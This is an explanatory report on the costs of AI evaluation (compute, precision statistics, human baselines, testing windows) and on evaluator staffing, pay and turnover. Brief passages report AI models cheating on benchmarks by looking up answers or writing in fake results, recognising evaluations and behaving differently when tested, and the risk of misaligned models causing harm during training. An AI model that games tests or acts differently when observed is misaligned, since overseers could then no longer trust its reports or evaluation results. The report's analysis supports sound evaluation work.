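Knowing the share of R&D compute used for planned tests would narrow the range by about 70%, far more than any other figure. Anthropic has already calculated a similar percentage for safety work, so it could probably calculate this one without a complete log of its computing. The figure would need to cover a full year, and the company would need to explain how it counted checkpoint tests, since that decision alone tripled the share in the ten-job log.

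## Working out how much testing a budget buys

An evaluation budget pays for computing, staff and test materials, in proportions that vary a lot from one evaluation to the next. The cost of a single evaluation is roughly:

cost = (tasks × repeats × models × settings × cost per run) + building the test + human comparison + grading + secure facilities

The part in brackets is the number of runs multiplied by the cost per run. Repeats are the attempts a model makes at the same task, which evaluators need because a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. "Models" includes every version tested, so if a developer makes a late change to an unreleased model, the evaluator may have to pay for all the runs again. Settings include the harness, the amount of reasoning and the compute limit. Trying three harnesses instead of one triples the number of runs. The cost per run is mostly what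 the developer charges for tokens, plus the cost of renting any machines the model works on.

Grading is the only remaining term that depends much on the number of runs. Building the test means writing the tasks and getting them to work. Human comparison means paying people to attempt the same tasks, so that a model's score can be compared with theirs. Secure facilities protect unreleased models and private tasks, and isolate the models being tested from real computer systems.

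The table shows the estimated cost of a hypothetical evaluation that runs 100 tasks six times each on two models in three settings, for 3,600 runs in all. Staff time costs $167 an hour, which is an all-in annual cost of $300,000 divided by 1,800 hours.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3,600 at $10 | $36,000 |
| Building the test | 100 tasks at $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Human comparison | Three four-hour attempts per task at $150 an hour | $180,000 |
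| Grading | Two people each spend half an hour on 360 suspicious runs | $60,000 |
| Secure facilities | One evaluation's share of the yearly cost | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | **$506,000** |

Computing is only 7% of this total. If the evaluator reuses the tasks and the human results to test two more models, the second evaluation costs $126,000. A budget of $5 million would buy nine evaluations built from scratch, or one new evaluation and 35 repeats. An institute that reports many evaluations may be reusing old tests, which is good value until models become too capable for those tests to measure.

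### What published benchmarks cost to run

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of what evaluations cost to run. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each.

That bill covers computing but not labour. The team built software to run tests on hundreds of machines at once, and they write that setting up a benchmark could previously take one person a week. If that person costs $300,000 a year, the week costs about $6,000. One pass of their cheapest benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, with one model in one set-up going through all the tasks, cost an average of $13.

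Costs also vary widely around the $1.84 average. Online Mind2Web, in which models use real websites, averaged more than $450 a pass. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on it would cost about $20,000, so they tested a cheaper model instead. The tightest budgets can therefore leave gaps in the results for the most expensive models, which are often the ones evaluators most need to test.

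Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many more benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the highest price of a pass divided by the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Work the model does | Tasks | Cost of one pass | Highest cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 102 | $0.19–$77 | $0.75 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $5–$1,610 | $5.40 |
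| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | $2–$510 | $11 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software faults | 50 | $4–$1,600 | $32 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 75 | about $5,500 | $73 |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 7 | $140–$840 (chips only) | $120 |
| PaperBench | Replicating AI papers | 20 | about $9,500 | $475 |

PaperBench is expensive because each run is a small research project. OpenAI's o1 model used about $400 of tokens on each of the 20 papers, or $8,000 in all. Grading the attempts against 8,316 criteria added $1,320, even with a cheap model, o3-mini. Most of the remaining cost is for renting a chip for 12 hours per paper. OpenAI also built a version that costs about $4,200 and checks only the code, without running it.

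On GAIA, which combines web search with reasoning, a pass costs between $7.80 and $2,829. Paying more does not reliably produce a higher score. One agent (a model together with its harness) cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6%. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found a ninefold difference in cost between two agents whose scores were two percentage points apart. They attribute this to the harness, but the two agents also used different models, so the harness may explain only part of it.

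Published evaluation costs can be far too high. Developers charge less for text that a model has already processed and can reload from a cache, but some cost trackers leave out this discount. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one pass through 50 coding tasks as $41.76, compared with the leaderboard's published figure of $489.29. This is a single case, but an evaluator who budgeted from the published figure would have set aside almost twelve times the amount needed. The GAIA maximum of $2,829 also leaves out caching discounts.

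*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800, and the total for 242 passes at about $46,000. The second figure comes from the same leaderboard's records as the $40,000 bill, after the team had added more runs, so it isn't really the independent reproduction that Hugging Face calls it.

All these prices are also getting old. Kapoor and colleagues used token prices from September 2025, and o1 has long been behind the frontier. The prices are still useful for comparing kinds of test, but a budget for December 2026 is better estimated by running ten tasks on the model in question and scaling the cost to the full number of tasks.

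### Why precision is expensive

A measured pass rate depends partly on luck. The standard error is the usual measure of how far it is likely to be from the model's true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a measured pass rate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of independent runs. If a model passes half the time, 100 runs give a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured rate will be within two standard errors of the true one, so between 40% and 60%. With 400 runs, the standard error is 2.5 points and the range is 45% to 55%. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many runs.

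At $1.84 a run, going from 100 runs to 400 raises the cost from $184 to $736, which hardly matters. At PaperBench's $475 a run, the same increase raises the cost from $47,500 to $190,000.

Comparing two models takes more runs because both scores are uncertain. Suppose one model truly passes 50% of the time and another 55%. With 400 runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the evaluator could easily measure no gap, or one twice as large. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points, half the true gap, would take about 800 runs per model. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number somewhat, because some of the random variation from the choice of tasks cancels out.

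Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If a model never does something dangerous in 300 runs, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it does so less than 1% of the time under those conditions. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without the behaviour, which would cost $5,500 at the leaderboard's average price and $1.4 million at PaperBench's.

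The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that the agent always solves provides almost no new information about how it would do on other tasks.

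To see how much this matters, suppose the agent passes half the time on the mixed third. Its overall pass rate is 50%, and the standard error becomes approximately:

√(0.167 ÷ number of tasks + 0.083 ÷ number of runs)

The first term comes from the differences between tasks, and repeats do nothing to reduce it.

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 5.0 points |
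| 100 tasks, four times each | 400 | 4.3 points |
| 400 tasks, once each | 400 | 2.5 points |

So quadrupling the runs by repeating the same tasks barely improves precision, and the full gain requires 300 new tasks. In the invented evaluation above, 300 extra runs at $10 each would cost $3,000, while building 300 tasks and paying for the human comparison would cost $1.14 million.

Repeats are still worth paying for because they show how reliable a model is. Hugging Face cites an agent on a customer-service benchmark that passed 60% of single attempts but only 25% of tasks on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight attempts on less than 2% of them. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. METR uses six repeats, or about 1,000 runs for a full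 evaluation of one model.

### Giving models more computing per task

Evaluators normally stop a run when the model has used a fixed number of tokens, and raising that limit increases scores as well as costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes 2026 experiments that measured how scores changed as the limit rose. Staff ran frontier models with limits from low to very high on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare.

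Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks. On mathematics and academic questions, where the highest limit was 5 million, the gain was about 22%. Models solved around 8% of AISI's own short hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. No model solved The Last Ones, a longer exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

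The effect on time horizons was larger. For hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best current models' horizon at an 80% success rate from about two hours to about 14 hours. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so the measured horizon is too short. It can also make progress look slower. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

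The price goes up too. Take 100 tasks with six repeats each and assume that tokens cost $1 per million on average:

- With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the 600 runs cost at most $1,500.
- With a limit of 50 million, they cost at most $30,000.
- If 60% of the runs end within 2.5 million tokens and the others use all 50 million, they cost up to $12,900.

The $1 price is a guess that assumes a lot of cheap cached text. At Claude Opus 4.1's list price of $15 per million input tokens without caching, one run of 50 million tokens would cost $750.

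AISI also found that the computing a task needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. At $1 per million tokens, a billion-token run costs $1,000, and 600 such runs cost $600,000. The relationship is based only on hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around it, so it is more useful for estimating a bill's order of magnitude than its exact amount.

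Larger limits don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Kapoor and colleagues had found that asking for more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their results need not conflict with AISI's, because the two studies varied different settings. For Anthropic's models, "high" reasoning allowed 4,096 tokens for thinking, while AISI changed the total number of tokens an agent could use on a whole task by factors of ten or more.

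A sensible way to spend a limited budget is to start with a low limit per task and raise it only for tasks the model has not solved, until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" along these lines, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. If the money runs out while the score is still rising, the evaluator should report the result as a lower bound.

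### Longer tasks need more human hours

A time horizon requires human times for comparison. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt most of its tasks, then averages the times of those who succeed. The cost is easy to calculate:

human comparison = tasks × attempts per task × hours per attempt × hourly pay

This was affordable while the tasks were short. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less. Models then became too capable for these tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

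*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of harder tasks for METR's November update and found that public models could now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. The table shows the cost of three human attempts at tasks of different lengths, at $150 an hour.

| Length of task | Cost per task | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
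| 1 hour | $450 | $22,500 |
| 8 hours | $3,600 | $180,000 |
| 27 hours | $12,150 | $607,500 |
| 160 hours (about a month's work) | $72,000 | $3.6 million |

These estimates are low because METR's average uses only successful attempts, and some people work for days and still fail. If a third of attempts failed after the full time, getting three successes per task would cost 50% more.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If an evaluator lengthened its tasks at the same rate, the cost of having people complete each task would grow about tenfold in a year. No evaluator's budget is likely to keep up with that for long. METR already uses experts' estimates for some tasks that have no reliable human times, and this will probably become more common as tasks get longer.

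*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for the small number of human attempts and for tasks that no human had completed. This widened the uncertainty ranges around the time horizons by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Cheap human comparisons may therefore be good enough for tracking a trend, but much less so for deciding whether a particular model has passed a fixed limit, such as 40 hours. The trend could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which remains untested.

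Paying participants less is another way to save. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they believe that cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 changed who took part in METR's study of how much AI speeds up programmers. A bigger problem was that some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. The study compared people with and without AI, so its results don't transfer directly to time horizons, but any evaluator who needs skilled people to work unaided may run into the same reluctance.

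### What fits into a testing window

The short windows and shared, capped connections that testers described to Axios limit the number of runs. An evaluator can work out the most that will fit:

maximum runs = days of testing × daily token limit ÷ tokens per run

For example, four testers share a limit of 1 billion tokens a day, so each gets 250 million. Each spends the first day setting up.

| Testing window | Days left for runs | Runs of 2.5 million tokens | Runs of 50 million tokens |
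|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 4 | 400 | 20 |
| Three weeks | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

With 20 runs and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 points, so the measured rate could easily fall between 28% and 72%. The tester must choose between a precise measurement at an allowance that is probably too small and a very rough one at a suitable allowance.

At $1 per million tokens, the tester could spend only $1,000 on tokens in the five-day window, however large its budget.

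Some developers may instead limit how many runs a tester can do at once. If the limit is ten and each run takes six hours, the tester can finish 40 a day, or 160 in four days. If both limits apply, the tester can finish only the lower of the two totals. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines in parallel, but extra machines don't help when the connection to the model is the bottleneck.

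Even with unlimited access, an evaluation takes longer than its runs. METR says its 1,000 or so runs should in theory take about a day. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because systems break, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs. A five-day window would close before METR finished its usual process. Money can pay for preparing tasks beforehand, keeping staff on call, and reading transcripts after the window closes. But if the developer releases the model in the meantime, the findings arrive too late to affect the release decision.

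More runs also can't correct for a model that behaves differently when tested. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise evaluations. The standard error accounts only for random variation. If a model avoids dangerous behaviour because it has recognised the test, ten thousand runs will give a precise estimate of how it behaves in tests but won't show how it behaves elsewhere.

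Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a check just before release comes too late because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing. Testing during training would give outsiders more time, but they would also have several versions of the model to test. This would raise the "models" term in the cost formula, so the same set of runs would cost four times as much for four checkpoints as for one finished model.

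### Cheaper testing, and where it fails

Falling prices are the easiest saving because they require nothing from evaluators. Kapoor and colleagues report that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. If every model on their leaderboard had the same price cut, the $320,000 version with eight repeats would cost $64,000. However, evaluators who pay for access to test models before release pay the new-model price. Larger token allowances can also cancel the saving. If tokens cost a fifth as much but each run uses 20 times as many, the run costs four times as much.

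For tests made up of simple questions, a small sample of the tasks can give nearly the same results as the full set. Hugging Face describes how researchers cut one such benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and cut the computing for another by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, the reported reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. That method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish between them.

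Removing the tasks that almost no earlier model could do is fine for ranking models but risky for safety testing, because a new dangerous ability would probably show up first on those tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also warns that its samples were modest, with 13 to 38 agents per benchmark on the leaderboard and only two harnesses for each. An evaluator could follow routine progress with a small sample of tasks and still run all the hardest ones.

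Automated grading saves a great deal of staff time, but it isn't always cheap. Grading PaperBench with o1 instead of o3-mini would have cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, twice the cost of the tokens for the attempts. The bigger worry is that code can pass every automatic test and still be something a colleague would refuse to use. METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

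Language models are more useful for finding runs that people should read. Kapoor and colleagues used them to search 1,634 transcripts and found agents looking up the answers online and writing in plausible results to get past the tests. They then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This can catch false alarms, but estimating how many cases the models missed also requires reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

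The same searches showed that one harness had real test examples in its instructions. The team had already paid for those runs and had to throw the results away. Searching the first few dozen transcripts before paying for the rest would be a cheap precaution.

AI has been less help with designing tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from one organisation, whose staff were judging proposals for their own field, and models are improving quickly. But for now it would be unwise to budget for a new test on the assumption that AI will do most of the design.

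Hugging Face thinks the largest saving would come from sharing results, since developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. Sharing works best for public models and public tasks. Full transcripts of a private test would reveal the tasks, and later models could then train on them or look them up. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the correct answers online, either in the benchmark's published dataset or in a research paper. Evaluators can avoid most of that risk by sharing only scores, settings and costs.

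## Counting evaluation staff and measuring losses to AI companies

Designing tests and reviewing what models did both take skilled people, so testing capacity depends on how many an evaluator employs and how long they stay. A common complaint is that there are too few of these people and that AI companies hire away the best. Public figures show roughly how many there are, but are a much poorer guide to who leaves and where they go.

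### Counting people who split their time

Someone who spends one day a week on evaluation counts as a fifth of an evaluator. Adding up these fractions gives the number of full-time equivalents (FTE). For each group of staff:

evaluation FTE = people × share of the year worked × share of working time spent on evaluation

The table applies this to an invented developer.

| Group | People | Share of year | Share of time | FTE |
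|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation specialists | 10 | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Evaluation specialists hired in October | 2 | 25% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Training researchers who test checkpoints | 20 | 100% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Safeguard engineers who also red-team | 6 | 100% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Biologists on two-month contracts | 8 | 17% | 100% | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **46** | | | **16.3** |

A critic could truthfully say that this company has 12 evaluators, and its press office that 46 people work on evaluation. The figure to compare with other organisations is 16.3. Like the spending figure, it depends on what counts as evaluation. Leaving out checkpoint tests, for example, would reduce it to 13.3.

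The easiest staffing figure to find for developers is total headcount, but it is a poor measure of how many people build models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That total includes staff in sales, data-centre contracting, recruitment and accounting. A lot of the hiring was presumably commercial, since the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

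Using total headcount as the denominator can make testing appear to shrink when it hasn't. If Anthropic had employed 50 evaluators on both dates, their share of the staff would have fallen from 5.3% to 0.9%, even if the number of people building models had hardly changed. A better denominator is the number of people who develop models, including researchers, the engineers who run training systems, and the staff who prepare data. Anyone who has only the total headcount must assume what share of it develops models.

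### Current headcounts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has "100+" technical staff. The figure probably dates from before October 2026, because the same page still lists Jade Leung as chief technology officer, a post she was due to leave at the end of September. AISI's technical staff do other research as well as testing. If they spent half their time on testing, AISI would have the equivalent of about 50 full-time evaluators, but half is an arbitrary assumption, as it was for the budget.

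CAISI's budget gives a rough idea of how many staff it could employ. At IFP's all-in figure of about $350,000 per technical employee, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43. Spending on computing and contracts would reduce those numbers, while hiring cheaper junior staff would raise them.

IFP assumes that an evaluation organisation needs one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, and describes this as in line with AISI and METR. But METR lists seven operations staff for its 25 technical staff, or one for every 3.6, so using IFP's ratio to estimate METR's total staff from its technical headcount would give too low a number.

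At about $370,000 per person, the spending range given earlier for Apollo Research, $1.8 million to $10 million a year, would support 5 to 27 FTE evaluation staff. This estimate is far too wide to show whether Apollo is growing.

| Organisation | Number | Date | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 100+ | Mid-2026 | Technical staff on all its research |
| CAISI | Blank (29–43 implied by budget) | Fiscal 2026 | All staff |
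| METR | 25 | Late 2026 | Technical staff |
| Apollo Research | Blank (5–27 implied by spending) | 2026 | Evaluation FTE |
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | All employees |
| OpenAI | 770 | 2023 | All employees; too old to use |
| Google DeepMind | Blank | | |

The OpenAI figure comes from The Information, which put Anthropic's headcount at 300 in the same year. Anthropic has since grown almost eighteenfold, so the three-year-old OpenAI figure could be wrong by a large factor.

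AISI and METR together have at least 125 technical staff. Adding the highest estimates for CAISI and Apollo brings the number of outside specialists to about 195. The table compares both figures with Anthropic's headcount, using several assumptions about how many of its employees develop models.

| Share of Anthropic staff who develop models | People | Per outside specialist, if there are 195 | Per outside specialist, if there are 125 |
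|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (total headcount) | 5,300 | 27 | 42 |
| 50% | 2,650 | 14 | 21 |
| One-third | 1,770 | 9 | 14 |
| 20% | 1,060 | 5 | 8 |

Anthropic has 27 to 42 employees for every outside specialist. If a third of its staff develop models, that is 9 to 14 developers per specialist. Both ratios understate how outnumbered the evaluators are, because the outside specialists test several companies' models and the table includes only one company. The table also counts all of AISI's technical staff as specialists. Counting half of AISI's staff and all of METR's would give 75 specialists and raise the low-count ratios to 71 for total headcount and 24 under the one-third assumption.

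Internal testers should be counted in a separate ratio. The 50 to 300 evaluation staff assumed earlier for Anthropic would be 1–6% of all its employees. If a third of employees develop models, the evaluation staff would be 3–17% of that group.

### Comparing pay

AISI pays well by the standards of British public research. The table compares AISI's pay scale, from Tech Nation's undated advertisement *Cyber Security researcher*, with pay for posts advertised by The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Conversions from pounds use the same exchange rate as the budgets. The table also includes Apollo's advertised range, given earlier.

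| Post | Advertised pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, research associate | £45,505–£51,465 | $61,000–$69,000 |
| Turing, senior research associate | £57,000–£58,482 | $76,000–$78,000 |
| AISI, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$101,000 |
| AISI, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $114,000–$127,000 |
| AISI, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$154,000 |
| AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $168,000–$181,000 |
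| AISI, level 7 | £145,000 | $195,000 |
| Apollo Research, scientist or engineer | £100,000–£200,000 | $135,000–$270,000 |
| US federal scale, top of GS-15 (2025) | $195,200 | $195,200 |

AISI manages this by adding a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At level 7 the base salary is £68,770 and the allowance is £76,230, more than half the total. Without the allowance, a level 3 researcher would earn £35,720, less than a research associate at the Turing. A 2024 advertisement from the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, gives the same base pay for levels 4 and 6 and the same maximum allowance at level 6, so the scale may not have kept up with inflation. The advertisement also lists an employer pension contribution averaging 27%, which would add about £18,600 a year on a base salary of £68,770. A comparison of advertised pay leaves this out.

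GS-15, the highest grade on the main US federal pay scale, has a maximum salary of $195,200 in the Washington area, almost exactly what AISI pays at level 7. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leads more, which it could do under special hiring powers for scientific posts.

Pay at AI developers is harder to put in the same table because so much of it is stock. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's average compensation cost was $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. That cost, which is not the same as salary, comes to about $1.28 million a year. The monthly figure matches $1.7 billion divided among the 5,300 people employed at the end of the quarter. If average headcount over the quarter was nearer 4,800, the yearly cost per employee was about $1.42 million.

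EconoTimes reports first-half personnel expenses of $3.152 billion, with stock-based pay up by $1.9 billion on the year before, so stock must have made up at least 60% of that total. If the same was true in the third quarter, the $1.28 million average included at least about $770,000 of stock and at most about $510,000 of cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes.

Someone in the middle of AISI's level 6 earns about $174,000. The average Anthropic employee costs the company up to three times that without stock and about seven times that with it. These ratios compare a company-wide average accounting cost with the salary for one grade, so they could be far off for any particular job offer. Advertised base salaries for evaluation jobs at METR and the developers would make a fairer comparison. Still, most of the gap seems to come from equity, which a government institute can't offer.

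### What Anthropic's share offering changes

Stock in a private company is hard to sell. Anthropic made this easier in February 2026 by offering to buy up to $6 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026). Since the company listed in November, its shares have had a public price every trading day, so job candidates can compare a stock grant with a salary much more easily.

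Existing shareholders received little money from the offering itself. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the final pricing, the company was to sell 801 million of the 825 million shares and existing holders the other 24 million. The larger change for staff was permission to sell afterwards. On the first trading day after the prospectus, non-founder directors and officers, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). These shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83.

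Most of what they own is still locked up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that these first sales are capped at 10% of the group's restricted securities. MarketWatch lists further releases for Anthropic's shareholders on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and another of 1.7 billion shares after the company reports its 2026 results.

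The listing could move staff in either direction, because it makes Anthropic's offers more attractive to an evaluator on a public salary but also makes some Anthropic employees rich enough to take a large pay cut. On the day trading began, Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many of them were about to become millionaires. A researcher with several million dollars in shares can afford to work at AISI for £135,000. The lock-up need not delay that move, because former employees can sell on the same dates as current ones. Vesting is a stronger reason to stay, since people who leave a company usually lose the stock they have not yet earned. Less than three weeks after the listing, it is too early to see either effect in staff numbers.

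### Who is known to have left

Several senior people left or changed posts in 2026.

| Who | When | Went to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's director | April | Blank | Fired within days of being hired |
| His replacement at CAISI | A few months later | Blank | Blank; he resigned |
| AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung | End of September | AISI vice-chair; adviser to the government's AI Taskforce; part-time fellowship at Stanford | Personal circumstances |
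| Three senior CAISI officials | Planned in October | The White House | Poor coordination with the Commerce Department |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher at Anthropic | September | Blank | Fear that AI could cause human extinction |

None of these is a documented move from an evaluator to a developer, the kind of loss the complaint is about. This doesn't show that such moves are rare, because newspapers don't report it when a junior engineer leaves METR for OpenAI, and the engineer may announce it only on a professional networking site.

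CAISI's losses look mostly political. The centre had no permanent leader after its second director resigned, and in November the head of its parent institute was also its acting director, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the planned transfer of three officials, citing a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to help run the centre six months earlier. CAISI would lose three experienced people, but they would stay in government and might go on directing its tests.

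AISI's leadership also changed. Leung's new roles, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), keep some of her time at the institute, so she would be a partial loss in an FTE count. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been interim director. By the end of November AISI had two directors, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). An interim director handing over the job is very weak evidence of whether an institute can keep its staff.

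Neither institute appears to publish a turnover or vacancy rate. The closest thing to official evidence is the AI Safety Institute's 2024 job advertisement, which offered the post as a loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months. People on secondment normally return to their original employer. If everyone on a team served an 18-month term and nobody extended, two-thirds of the team would leave each year even if AI developers hired none of them. AISI's overall turnover is presumably much lower, but a figure for it would need to separate finished secondments from resignations.

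### Why people leave

The pay gap is large enough to explain many departures, but its size doesn't show how many it causes. People who accept a public salary already know they could earn more elsewhere, and some leave for other reasons.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Coxon's resignation from an AI developer, a clear case of someone leaving over mission. The same motive can lead an evaluator to join a developer, if the evaluator believes that a safety team inside a company has more influence over a model than an outside tester who gets four days with it.

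Access to models and computing is another reason, apart from pay, for evaluation staff to move to AI companies. AISI has priority use of public supercomputers and can test some models before release, so it is better placed than most evaluators. But a researcher at a developer can work with unreleased models every day and see how they were trained, which METR could not match by raising salaries.

Career stage also affects how departures should be counted. The AI Security Institute recruits for one of its teams at every level from junior to principal research scientist, and a junior researcher may always have planned to leave after two years. It would be wrong to count that person as lost because of low pay, even if the next job paid three times as much.

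To separate these reasons, an evaluator could ask each departing employee which single change would have kept them: more pay, a longer contract, better access, different management, or nothing. The answers would be imperfect, since people tend to be polite when they leave, but they would help show which departures money could prevent. If AISI raised the pay of 100 technical staff by £30,000 each, it would spend £3 million a year, or about 5% of its annual budget. If three people stayed who would otherwise have left, the cost would be £1 million per person kept. The raise would keep nobody if everyone who left was finishing a secondment or unhappy with the politics.

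### Moves in the other direction

Developers also lose people to evaluators. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined the British government. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Below them, AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

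This movement of staff between AISI and developers arguably helps evaluation. Someone who has trained models at a developer knows which checkpoints exist, how to get the best performance out of a model, and where a company's own tests are likely to be weak. People who go from AISI to a developer take good testing habits with them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations in the system cards described earlier, so an evaluator who moves to a company and keeps testing still contributes to the field. Total testing capacity may rise if the developer gives that person more computing power.

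Independent capacity still falls, however, and outsiders can't easily check work done inside a company. Evaluators who hope to be hired by a developer may also be reluctant to embarrass it. Those who arrive from a developer can have a financial conflict of interest, which the share offering has made more obvious. A researcher who left Anthropic for AISI this winter might hold locked-up Anthropic shares well into 2027 while testing the company's models, and a bad result could reduce the shares' value. An institute can keep such people off tests of their former employer, but then it makes less use of the knowledge it hired them for.

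### Calculating the loss rate

The yearly loss rate to developers is:

loss rate = staff who left for developers during the year ÷ average staff over the year

Both numbers need to cover the same group, such as technical staff. Average staff is best calculated from monthly counts, though the average of the counts at the start and end of the year is usually close enough.

A hypothetical institute grows from 90 technical staff to 110 over a year, for an average of 100. During that year, 18 people leave, seven of them for AI developers, and 38 join, five of them from developers.

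- Total turnover is 18%.
- The loss rate to developers is 7%.
- The net loss to developers is two people, or 2%.

Dividing by the number of staff at the start of the year would give a loss rate of 7.8%, and dividing by the number at the end would give 6.4%. The difference would be much larger for an organisation that doubled in size.

The effect on testing also depends on how long it takes to replace people. If each post stays empty for six months and the new employee then works at half speed for four months, the institute loses eight months of work per leaver. The seven who went to developers would account for 56 months, or 4.7 person-years, which is almost 5% of the institute's annual capacity. All 18 leavers would account for 12 person-years, most of it from the 11 who did not go to developers.

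Replacement can take longer in government. The AI Security Institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but some posts need security vetting. The middle vetting levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. If vetting kept each post empty for nine months instead of six, the seven departures would result in a loss of 6.4 person-years.

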